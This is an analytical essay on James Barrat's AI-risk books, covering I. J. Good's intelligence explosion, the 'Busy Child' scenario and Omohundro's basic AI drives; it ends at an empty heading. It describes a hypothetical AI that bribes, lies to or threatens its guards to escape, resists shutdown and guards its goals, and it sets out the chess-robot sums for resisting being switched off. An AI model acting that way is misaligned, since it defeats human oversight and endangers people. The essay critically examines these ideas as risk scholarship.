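# James Barrat's warnings of an intelligence explosion, from Our Final Invention (2013) to 2026

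## How Barrat came to the subject, and what he found out about I. J. Good

James Barrat (born 1960) is an American documentary filmmaker who has written two books on the dangers of artificial intelligence, *Our Final Invention* (2013) and *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025). He claims that AI systems able to improve themselves could end human control of the future, and perhaps human life. He came to the subject from television. *James Barrat*, a biography from his lecture agency, Macmillan Speakers, lists National Geographic specials such as *The Gospel of Judas* (2006) and *Herod's Lost Tomb* (2010), and a film on Zika and Ebola for the American public broadcaster PBS (2016). He has also made films for the Discovery Channel.

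*Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013, nine months before *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential book on the same worry. Unlike Bostrom, Barrat wrote for people "with no technical background", as he said in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017). His interviewer thought the book a better introduction to the subject than Bostrom's. A novelist who hosted him on a podcast for Boing Boing (2017) called it the "gateway drug" that got him thinking about AI risk. These are only two readers, but their responses show that Barrat brought an argument developed by a small circle to people outside it.

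Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all such tasks. One way to get from AGI to ASI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, the improved version makes the next improvement, and so on. If that happened quickly, the result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted and named in 1965.

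### From enthusiast to critic

In 2000 Barrat was working on a TLC film about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew. He interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel. Kurzweil, as Barrat recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, expected only good from machines smarter than people. He thought medicine would defeat ageing, implants would make us superintelligent too, and we would eventually move our minds from our bodies into something more durable. Brooks insisted that robots would be allies. Kurzweil was calm because the machines would be our own work. "It won't be some alien invasion of robots coming over the hill," he told Barrat, according to Barrat's account in Science Book a Day (2013).

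Clarke, at home in Sri Lanka, thought it "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind". Intelligence, he told Barrat, "will win out".

Others have told this as a conversion story. An older biography from Macmillan Speakers says Clarke's gloom gave Barrat the idea for the book, and Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, wrote that the Clarke interview transformed Barrat's views entirely. But in WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a public television interview, Barrat said that he began the book around 2009 as "kind of a celebration". He had been reading Kurzweil, and he liked the idea that the internet might be growing an intelligence of its own, like a giant brain. Then he kept hitting "pockets of turbulence", and Clarke's remark was one of them. By this account, he was still an enthusiast nine years after the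 trip to Sri Lanka. The interviews he did with AI researchers for the book seem to have changed his view, with Clarke's remark at the back of his mind.

Barrat credits Clarke with the argument that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent animals, not the fastest or strongest, and that once they share the planet with something more intelligent, it will steer instead. The idea is probably Clarke's, though the wording is probably Barrat's. In 2013 Barrat gave the line in his own voice to both Smithsonian magazine and Science Book a Day. In 2017 he told Mountain Beltway that Clarke had said "something like" it, and by 2026 he was presenting it as the way Clarke put it to him.

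This is a good argument for taking the subject seriously, and it does not require the machines to be conscious or to hate anyone. But it generalises from one case, the rise of humans over other animals, and intelligence was not the only cause of that rise. When Seth Baum restated the argument in his Scientific American review of the book, titled *Our Final Invention*, he added "our capable hands" to it. A machine could also beat every human at every intellectual task and still have no aims of its own. Clarke, Barrat told Smithsonian magazine, was not specific about what would happen. Barrat later filled that gap with the AI developer Steve Omohundro's theory of basic AI drives, which are aims such as self-protection that would help a system reach almost any goal.

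Barrat also noticed during his research that AI experts would lecture for 45 or 50 minutes and then mention, just before the end, that the technology might create problems nobody could control, or might destroy us. The second chapter of *Our Final Invention* is titled "The Two-Minute Problem" after this habit, though by 2026 he remembered it as the "five minute problem". When he described it on WXXI, the host, Evan Dawson, replied that it no longer fits everyone, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic now spend much of their interviews on the dangers.

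This is a filmmaker's impression, and Barrat gives no count of lectures. It suggests that people in the field knew of the worry and did not think it absurd. It is harder to tell whether they gave it too little time, because speakers who spent two minutes on the danger at the end of a talk might have thought it unlikely or distant. Barrat partly concedes this. The first reason he gave Smithsonian magazine for the lack of action was that some experts thought human-level AI too far off to worry about, which is a disagreement about timing rather than evasion. He also said that many AI makers won contracts from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and did not want to raise issues they considered political. Another reason was normalcy bias, the habit of not reacting to a disaster in the making. He blamed the public's calm on Hollywood films, in which the humans always win.

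### Good's argument of 1965

Barrat wanted to know where the idea of an intelligence explosion had come from and whether one was possible, which led him to Irving John Good (1916–2009). During the Second World War, Good worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, as the main statistician under Alan Turing and others. According to his CV, hosted by Virginia Tech (2004), he also produced more than half the theory for using Colossus, the first large-scale electronic digital computer. He moved to Virginia Tech, in Blacksburg, in 1967.

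In his chapter on Good, which the website io9 printed as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat links Good's wartime work to his later theory. Having seen machines help save the world once, Good could easily imagine them doing it again. The more direct prompt was neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn by strengthening connections between simple units. Good had read the psychologist Donald Hebb on how neurons learn, and IBM had hired him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. In a 1996 interview that Barrat cites, Good said that this work moved him to write his essay. A machine that could learn might learn to make itself smarter.

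The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
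5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof". It is nearly a proof up to step 3, because a machine defined as better at everything is also better at design. Step 3 also gives the first turn of the loop. If humans built the ultraintelligent machine, it is the best that human designers could manage, and a better designer should be able to improve on it, provided there is anything left to improve.

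The first problem is in step 4. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, on some scale, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before because the easy gains are gone. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each gain is *r* times the last, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. Good's premises are consistent with any value of *r* and any length of cycle. A redesign that needs new chips or slow experiments might take years, however clever the designer is. So "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine may well design a better one, but the argument doesn't show how fast or how far the process goes, or whether each step is harder than the last.

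Good made one guess about the gap between a human-level machine and an ultraintelligent one. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that they could have an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Good gives no calculation for the doubling in the passage Barrat quotes.

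Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist Barrat relies on most, saw the gap as well. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky starts from Good's paragraph, asks what growth rates to expect when a mind reinvests its intelligence in improving itself, and calls the subject an open problem in the heading of his last chapter. Barrat has been more confident. He told Mountain Beltway that the tools for building AGI would probably include software that programs itself, so the ingredients of an explosion would be ready when AGI arrived, and that we would probably pass AGI "at a thousand miles an hour". This forecast about software needs its own evidence, because Good's premises do not supply it.

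Good also thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. Popular retellings tend to skip this condition, though most of Good's abstract is about a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. Barrat, by contrast, worries that people might build the machine without that understanding. He describes neural networks as black-box systems, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but do not understand what happens in between.

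### The note from Blacksburg

Barrat complains that people who quote Good nearly always leave out the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He says they also leave out the end of the line about the last invention, where Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The second omission is less universal than Barrat suggests, since Bostrom quotes the condition in full in *Superintelligence* (2014).

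Together these lines show that Good wanted the machine built soon and knew that it could go wrong. In a 1962 chapter he had already predicted overpopulation once machines had helped to eliminate disease, and unemployment once they had designed cheap robots, and he expected the machines to suggest remedies for both. His condition about docility likewise relies on the machine to solve a problem it creates. Barrat reads the condition as an admission that we will not know how to control such a machine ourselves. That seems right, and it makes the condition nearly circular, because a machine that will tell us truthfully how to control it is one we already more or less control.

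Barrat had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil. Some time after Good died in April 2009, Barrat drove to Blacksburg to talk to Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and companion for some thirty years, told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but that she would have to go through his papers to say more. On Barrat's last day there, she gave him a copy of a short autobiography by Good, which he read in his car. Good had written it in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for engineers, gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. He submitted it, but nobody read it out at the ceremony.

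In it, Good writes playfully in the third person and quotes his old opening sentence about survival. He wrote that sentence during the Cold War and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He says that international competition means we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and adds of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

Nobody seems to have published the note, so we have to rely on Barrat's transcription for its wording. Other records support the circumstances, since the IEEE Computer Society and Good's CV both list the 1998 award. The CV doesn't mention a change of mind, and the excerpts from his acceptance speech in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* are about Turing, chess and the brain, not extinction. Barrat's chapter has small mistakes. It puts Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley when he worked in Hut 8, and dates the Perceptron job to 1960 where the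 CV has 1958/59. But Pendleton remembered the change of heart before she found the paper, and there is no particular reason to doubt the quotation.

The note proves that Good, who thought up the intelligence explosion as a way to save humanity, came to suspect that it would be the end of us. Its argument is thin. Good gives one reason, competition between countries, which explains only why nobody will stop. Each government fears that a rival will get there first, so each carries on, even if all of them would rather that nobody did. Good does not explain why machines that had taken over would wipe people out, and he says nothing new about whether the explosion would happen at all. Nor does he give a probability, though he was a lifelong Bayesian, a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief. His friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat that Good had even put a probability on the existence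 of God, raising it from zero to 0.1 late in life.

### What Barrat took from others

Barrat has openly credited others for the ideas in his book. He told Smithsonian magazine in 2013 that Good, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Omohundro, among others, had laid the foundations, and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were almost alone in working on the problem. Gareth John, a critical reviewer, lists more than a dozen experts whose views the book draws on, including Kurzweil, Bostrom and Google's Peter Norvig. In 2026 Barrat said on WXXI that he "didn't originate most of these ideas", though he claimed some of them and said he had "put the curve on the ball".

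Barrat owes the most to Yudkowsky, who he says has worked on the risk of extinction from AI since 2000. Yudkowsky's project was "friendly AI". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that a friendly AI would use its vast intelligence to improve human welfare, while an unfriendly one might pursue some arbitrary goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. In the 2013 book, Barrat mostly writes "friendliness" where people would now say "alignment", which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with what humans want.

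Yudkowsky also supplied the idea Barrat's case relies on most, that a machine could kill us without hating us. Barrat quoted Yudkowsky's best-known line to Smithsonian magazine, which says that an AI neither loves nor hates you but can use your atoms "for something else". The first chapter of *Our Final Invention* makes the same point with molecules instead of atoms, and the book also compares us to field mice, whose dens we plough under without any ill will.

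When Smithsonian magazine asked Barrat what was new in his thinking, he said that people would misuse AI on the way to human-level machines, and that accidents and crimes would come well before any superintelligence. He did not mention the intelligence explosion or the drives.

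## The argument of Our Final Invention (2013)

Barrat opens the book with a story about a machine that outwits its makers, and spends the other fifteen chapters arguing that something like it could happen. He never sets the argument out as a list, but it comes to this:

1. Somebody will build AGI, perhaps within a few decades.
2. The AGI will improve itself and soon become an ASI.
3. It will have drives that nobody programmed, because they help with almost any goal.
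4. Those drives will conflict with human needs, since people use resources the machine could use and might try to switch it off.
5. Companies and governments are competing to be first, so they will not take enough care.
6. So disaster is likely unless people prepare for it.

Barrat concludes that extinction is likely, not just possible, unless people start careful preparations at once. He gives no probability and doesn't say how much preparation would be enough, which makes the claim hard to test.

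### The Busy Child

The AI in the story is known to its makers as the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer at 36.8 petaflops, or 36.8 million billion calculations a second, about twice the speed of a human brain by Barrat's estimate. It is rewriting the parts of its program that govern learning, problem solving and decision making. Each rewrite takes minutes and raises its intelligence by 3 percent. It took in a vast amount of human knowledge from the internet before its makers, expecting an intelligence explosion, disconnected it from every network. It passes human level, and "in just two days" it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

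By then the Busy Child has a reason to escape. Whatever its goal is, it will fail if someone turns it off, and it would do better with more resources. It can get out only through the people guarding it, so it might promise them wealth, long life or protection from a rival country's AI, and it might lie or make threats. Barrat expects it to succeed, because the guards have to resist every attempt and a single failure would free it. Once free, it takes control of what it needs and uses molecular machines to turn the world's matter into material it can use. The waste heat kills anyone the machines have not already taken apart, and the Busy Child has no feelings about this either way.

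Barrat's sums for the growth are right. Intelligence grows like money at compound interest, so after *n* rewrites it is 1.03^*n* times what it was, and it takes about 234 rewrites to reach a thousandfold gain. Over two days, that is one rewrite every 12 minutes. But the result depends on every rewrite being worth the same 3 percent. Suppose instead that each gain is slightly smaller than the one before, so that 3 percent is followed by 2.97 percent, and so on:

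| Size of each gain | Growth after 234 rewrites | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 percent | 1,000 times | None |
| 0.4 percent smaller than the last | About 90 times | About 1,700 times |
| 1 percent smaller than the last | About 15 times | Just under 20 times |

In the middle row, the machine still reaches a thousandfold gain, but it takes nearly six days. In the bottom row, it never gets there. Barrat's argument has the same gap as Good's, because he gives no reason why the two-hundredth rewrite should help as much as the first. Later rewrites might even help more, since a better programmer may find better tricks, and the two-day estimate would then be too long.

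A machine 15 times more intelligent than its guards might still persuade them to release it. The difference matters more for how much warning people get. Kurzweil assumed that change would come slowly enough for people to learn from their mistakes and correct the machines. Barrat replied that companies were already building software that learns and improves its own code, although he accepted that nobody had yet designed software that was aware of itself. Such software shows that self-improvement can start, but not how large each gain will be. A researcher about to join OpenAI told Der Spiegel (2026) that algorithmic self-improvement still depended on humans.

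Other numbers in the story are also imprecise. The Busy Child stays on one supercomputer, so the whole thousandfold gain must come from better programming. Barrat also describes it solving problems billions or even trillions of times faster than a human, though its hardware is only twice as fast as a brain. It measures its progress with IQ tests, which rank people against each other and have no zero point, so "a thousand times more intelligent" has no meaning on that scale. A rewrite of its program could also raise one ability and lower another.

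Barrat's passage on molecular machines wrongly says that if each replicator took a minute and a half to copy itself, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Getting from one to 68.7 billion takes 36 doublings, which at 90 seconds each would take 54 minutes. The ten-hour figure fits a copying time of 1,000 seconds, which Eric Drexler used in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularised nanotechnology. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's passage, which also gives ten hours and "over 68 billion". The magazine COMPUTE! (1987) gave the same numbers with a copying time of 15 minutes, and perhaps somebody turned 15 minutes into 1.5.

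The slip makes Barrat's scenario slower than his assumption implies, so it does not weaken his case. It is harder to say whether anyone, or anything, could build such a replicator. Drexler imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals. He wrote that it would need materials, energy and instructions, and doubling stops when any of these runs out.

### Drives that nobody programmed

Barrat never says what the Busy Child's goal is. He thinks it hardly matters, a view he bases on Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of that presentation, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. The goal can be anything, and the system can be a neural network or any other design. Saying that such a system "wants" something means only that it chooses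 actions that bring it about.

His example is a robot built to play chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so by its own standard a shutdown is about the worst thing that can happen. Suppose the robot expects to win *W* more games if it stays on, and there is a probability *p* that its owner will switch it off. Its expected number of wins is then (1 − *p*)*W*. If resisting would lower the probability to *q* but mean *c* fewer wins, the robot can expect more wins by resisting whenever *c* is less than (*p* − *q*)*W*. With 10,000 wins ahead of it and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, the robot would give up almost 100 of them to remove the risk, even if nobody had programmed it to fear death.

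Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized this as the advice that if you want to play good chess, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea, while some people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face and screaming.

Self-preservation is one of four drives that Barrat discusses. The list comes from an earlier paper, in which Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, derived them all from the pursuit of goals:

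- **Efficiency.** A machine that gets more out of the same time, energy and matter gets further towards its goal, so it will improve its algorithms, compress its data and eventually redesign its hardware.
- **Self-preservation.** A machine that no longer exists can't pursue its goal. It may hide resources or make copies of itself.
- **Resource acquisition.** More energy, matter, space and time help with almost any goal. Unless the goal gives weight to other people, the machine has no reason to care whom it takes them from.
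- **Creativity.** New ideas, algorithms and devices can open up better routes to the goal than the ones the machine already has.

Omohundro thought the best of these traits could bring peace and prosperity, and the worst could bring widespread destruction. He wrote that an agent with only the first three would act like "an obsessive paranoid sociopath", a line reproduced in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*.

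Omohundro also argued that a machine will try to keep its goals unchanged, a drive that is not on the list of four but is important in Barrat's story. If someone rewrote a book-loving agent to burn books, the future would go badly by the agent's present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is why Barrat thinks it is too late to program friendliness into the Busy Child once it is running. Omohundro allowed three unusual exceptions. A machine might change its goal if the goal is about its own stored form, if storing the goal takes so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile, or if adding a desire for revenge would make others believe its threats.

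### What Omohundro proved

In 2026 Barrat told WXXI that Omohundro had "proved mathematically" that AI will covet resources and will not want anyone to turn it off. A related theorem exists, but its result is narrower.

The expected utility theorem goes back to John von Neumann's work on economics in the 1940s. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. As Omohundro puts it, an agent must behave as if it were maximising expected utility or be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel and ending up no better off.

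The theorem doesn't specify what the agent values. A robot that assigns the highest utility to shutting down when its owner asks satisfies it just as well as the chess robot does. To derive self-preservation, Omohundro also has to assume that the goal concerns the future, that the robot understands what the off switch does, and that nothing else in its goal outweighs staying on. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to this step, arguing that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That is true of an ordinary chess program, which has no representation of a plug, but Omohundro was describing a robot that makes plans about the physical world.

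Omohundro's argument also depends on real machines coming to resemble the ideal agent. He expects this because a self-improving AI would look for its own irrationalities and remove them, so long as this did not take too many resources. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about engineering, and he attached conditions to it. In the passage on the chess robot that Goodreads reproduces from the book, the robot resists shutdown "without special precautions". Omohundro gave a good argument that a capable planner with a simple, open-ended goal would have these drives by default, but he did not prove that every advanced AI will have them.

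### From the drives to human extinction

A machine could protect itself and collect resources without killing anyone. Barrat argues that it might still kill people for the atoms in their bodies, with as little concern as farmers have for the field mice whose dens they destroy. He also argues that a machine that expects to last for ever will meet more threats than a mortal creature and has longer to prepare for them, so it might remove dangers that would not arise for a thousand years. People would always be among those dangers, because they built the machine and could build a rival to it.

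This follows only if the machine's goal has no natural stopping point. A robot built to win one tournament doesn't need the planet. The goal also has to give people little or no weight, and attacking them has to serve that goal better than trading with them or leaving them alone. Barrat thinks the last condition would hold because a machine a thousand times more intelligent than us could easily defeat us. This step therefore depends on how fast the Busy Child's intelligence grows, since a machine only somewhat more capable than people would have more to lose from a fight.

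Barrat calls it a fallacy to assume that a superintelligence will dislike humans, and just as irrational to assume that it will love them. Humans evolved among other humans, where empathy was an advantage, and a machine would have no such history. He also describes how a machine could cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. In a passage that Goodreads lists among the book's most quoted, an AI told to keep you safe might imprison you at home, and one told to make you happy might stimulate your brain's pleasure centres without end. A capable machine given a badly stated request could cause this kind of harm even if it had no drive for survival or resources.

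Barrat warns against treating machines as people but does so himself. He asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice, and says that the prospect of destruction makes the chess robot "downright angry". His argument doesn't require a machine to be angry or to resent its captors, but a reader who takes the prison scene literally might think it does.

### Black boxes

Barrat has a separate reason for doubting that anyone could make such a machine safe. He expected neural networks to play a big part in AGI, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. He grouped neural networks with genetic algorithms, programs that people breed by trial and selection. Because both are black-box systems, he argues, their output "can't ever be predicted", so they can never be "truly and verifiably" safe.

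His description is slightly wrong because it counts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, among its inputs. The weights are the inner workings, and anyone who has the file can look at them, but people cannot say what millions of them mean together. Research may reduce that ignorance, so "never" is too strong. Engineers can also make some systems safer without understanding them. For example, a mechanical stop will limit a motor whatever the network controlling it does. A stop like that would be little help with the Busy Child, because its most dangerous output is conversation.

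Barrat also cites failures of complex systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and Wall Street's high-speed trading in 2010. These examples support the modest claim that people will not foresee every failure in a system they only partly understand.

The black-box argument is also in tension with the claim that AI will have predictable drives. Barrat reports Omohundro's view that we can know "with some precision" how advanced AI will behave, yet his first chapter says that any behaviour we can imagine for an ASI is potentially as true as any other. If its behaviour were beyond prediction, nobody could predict the drives either. The two claims are compatible only in a weaker form, in which people might predict that a machine will seek resources without knowing what it will do with them. And a network that people can't read may be no easier for the network itself to read,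 which would slow the rewriting that the Busy Child finds so easy.

### The race to be first

Barrat argues that developers will not be careful because of first-mover advantage. If an AI improves itself quickly, a short lead soon becomes a long one, and "whomever controls ASI controls the world". That would intensify the competition between countries that Good had feared. In the Busy Child story, the machine exploits this rivalry by offering to protect its makers from whatever the other side is building.

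Barrat borrows Vinge's comparison of the AI race to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither side attacked because both would die. In the passage Goodreads reproduces, Barrat says the AI race has no such restraint. The work is secret, so nobody knows who is ahead and "everyone will assume someone else is". Whoever wins will be the first to face the Busy Child.

A government that believed Barrat would have no reason to race, since the winner would lose control of the machine and die with everyone else. His argument therefore requires the racers either to doubt the danger or to think they could manage it better than their rivals. The second is easy to believe, because a government that expects someone to build ASI whatever it does may reason that it at least has some chance of controlling its own machine. Each government can reason this way while believing that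 the whole race is a mistake, so persuading them of the danger would not be enough to stop them. They would also need grounds to believe that the others had stopped.

In 2013, Barrat thought the organisations working towards human-level AI included Google, DARPA and several small firms, among them Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), a review of the book, also mentions "stealth companies" and secret government projects. Barrat expected the government to win. He told WXXI in 2026 that this was what he "got really wrong". He had thought the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, was the likely winner because of what he remembered as a $50 billion secret budget, and most of the companies now in the lead did not yet exist.

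Most of the race argument still holds despite the mistake, because companies have rivals too. The part about secrecy is weaker, because a company that sells its models shows competitors roughly what those models can do, whereas a spy agency would show them nothing.

### Dates and polls

The publisher's description of the book says AI could match human intelligence "in as little as a decade", which would have been 2023. Barrat was less definite in the first chapter, where he wrote that some developers hoped for human-level AI in a little more than a decade, and that it would come "perhaps within your lifetime". In May 2026 he told WXXI that nobody had created AGI yet.

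Barrat also polled participants in AGI-11, a 2011 conference for people working on general AI. He and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel emailed them two questions after the conference. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90 percent expected it before 2100. About 85 percent thought it would be good for humankind.

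The people who agreed with Barrat about timing mostly disagreed with him about the outcome. But they could only mark the statement that AGI would be a net positive event "true" or "false", and several respondents complained about the lack of options. Someone who thought AGI would probably be wonderful, but had a one in ten chance of killing everybody, might well have marked "true". The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on AGI, so they were probably more hopeful about it than most computer scientists.

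The book cites another forecast, of a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. These figures match the results of an informal poll at an Oxford conference in January 2011, which Sandberg and Bostrom reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They received 35 replies, fewer than half from people in computing, AI or robotics, and told readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". Their question about outcomes was better than Barrat and Goertzel's because respondents could spread their probabilities over five answers, from extremely good to extremely bad. Many put a lot of weight on both ends. That is closer to Barrat's view than the 85 percent suggests, since these respondents saw catastrophe as a serious possibility but not the only one.

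According to Barrat, experts expected the military or a large business to build human-level AI first. The Oxford poll only partly supports this, because Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant difference between the answers for industry, academia and the military.

### What Barrat proposed

Barrat writes much more in the book about the danger than about what to do. His main proposal is that people "develop a science for understanding and coexisting with" intelligent machines before they match us, as he put it in a note about the book on an online bookseller's author page. Otherwise, he says, we will have to rely on the machines' kindness.

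Barrat argues that developers should settle how an ASI will be disposed towards humans before they build one, because a machine that protects its goals will not let them do so afterwards. They would have to give it either a very large library of preferred behaviours or some reliable way to work out what people prefer. Barrat rejects the best-known ready-made answer, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov wrote the laws to generate plots, and in his stories they keep going wrong. In "Runaround", a robot sent to fetch a substance that is dangerous to it gets stuck between obeying and protecting itself, and walks in circles. Barrat adds that words like "injure" and "human" are too vague to program.

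Barrat uses the Busy Child scenario to show why he doesn't trust the other obvious precaution, cutting the machine off from the internet. Omohundro had similarly argued that a capable AI would treat each barrier to rewriting itself as another problem to solve. He preferred to accept self-improvement and build human values into the goals of the first systems.

All of this takes time, and Barrat has argued that competitors will not take it. He quotes Vinge's claim that a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will" build them. If Vinge is right, a science of coexistence would help only if the leading developers waited for it. Barrat told WXXI that he had long favoured something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can enter nuclear plants. Inspectors could at least let each competitor check what the others were building.

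## How the book was received, and the dispute over machine drives, 2013 to 2023

Most of the first reviewers liked *Our Final Invention*, but some had ties to Barrat or to the people he wrote about. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, disclosed his when he reviewed the book for a Scientific American blog in October 2013. He knew Barrat, who had sent him a free copy in the hope of a review. The book cites Baum's research, and Baum was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

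Baum welcomed the book as a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he called "dangerously optimistic", but he did not share Barrat's certainty. Baum's 2009 study had found AGI researchers divided about what would happen and when, and he wrote that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. He thought AI might turn out to be less or more transformative than Barrat expected, but that even an outside chance of disaster deserved serious attention. He rated a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid strike, which NASA already worried about.

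Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Air Force's Air University, attributes similar reasoning to Barrat, namely that a small chance of extinction is more urgent than a near-certain but limited harm, such as a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian. For example, a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. But this reasoning applies to any imaginable catastrophe with a probability above zero. It justifies work on AI only if the probability is more than negligible and the work would lower it. Baum's comparison with asteroids is relevant to the first condition. The second requires remedies, and Baum counted only "about half a chapter" on them in Barrat's book.

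Barrat more or less agreed. When Smithsonian magazine asked him which questions he had left unanswered, he began with "Solutions". He wanted a meeting like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, where researchers who had suspended work on recombinant DNA agreed on basic safety rules. He also mentioned Omohundro's "scaffolding", in which people prove that one AI is safe, use it to help build the next, and repeat the process. Reason's review, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, was by a self-described technological optimist whom the book had given "much to think about". It describes another idea from the book, in which some of an AI's components would expire by default, so a runaway explosion would stop on its own and leave researchers something to study. They would renew the components only as they proved each stage safe. Both schemes depend on proofs of safety, but Barrat doesn't explain where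 those would come from, and he says elsewhere that nobody can ever verify a neural network.

Luke Muehlhauser gave the book its warmest praise, saying that nobody had written a better one on what he considered the century's biggest problem. He was MIRI's executive director, as the publisher's blurb acknowledges, so he was praising a book that presents his own institute's work as urgent. The blurb also quotes the Washington Post's advice to read this book if you read just one on the subject. That line comes from *Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2013), an opinion column by Matt Miller, who had interviewed Barrat for his podcast. Miller wanted President Obama to set up a commission on AI in his next State of the Union address. He also reported Barrat's remark that an alarming number of highly placed people in AI had "bug out" houses. If true, this suggests they were worried, though a house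 would not protect them from the Busy Child, and rich people buy retreats for many reasons.

### The sceptical readers

The blog Bayesian Investor (2014) called the idea that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours the weakest claim in the book. Many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. The reviewer wanted Barrat to consider an AGI that takes years to pass human level, and to say whether someone who sees a 1 percent chance of the first AGI conquering the world should worry. This is a good criticism because the book's argument for extinction relies on a machine so far ahead that it has nothing to fear from us.

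The reviewer also thought Barrat was not curious enough about why experts disagreed with him. Barrat assumes that critics who ignore a step in the argument can't or won't think about it, but they have often rejected another step and concluded that this one doesn't matter. He was similarly quick to decide that Google had a secret AGI project because it would find AGI desirable, although Google's Peter Norvig denied it. The reviewer replied that Google may have known it lacked the skill to build AGI, a sensible view before it bought the AI company DeepMind.

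In *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (2016), Gareth John objected to the book's tone. John, a layman, agreed that AI could end in disaster but called the book "a rhetorical tract" disguised as an investigation. He listed a dozen or so asides in which Barrat assumes the worst, such as one about enjoying AGI's benefits "only if we live to enjoy them". He also noticed that Barrat often attributes feelings to machines. In one of the book's interviews, Yudkowsky corrects him for assuming that a superintelligence would be "so over" something.

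Not all of John's charges hold up. He sees a contradiction between Barrat's report of a vigorous debate among computer scientists and his complaint that few AGI makers had read any work on the dangers. But the debate was about whether designs based on the human brain would solve problems or create them, and people can argue about that without having read MIRI's papers. John is right to criticize the asides, because they show that Barrat had made up his mind. That doesn't make Barrat's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

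Berke's main complaint was that Barrat, Kurzweil and Bostrom all neglect technologies whose predicted disasters never came, such as nuclear weapons and space travel. She attributed this partly to deliberate cooperation and partly to technical limits and safeguards, so her examples also support Barrat's call to prepare.

### Deep Blue and the spaceship

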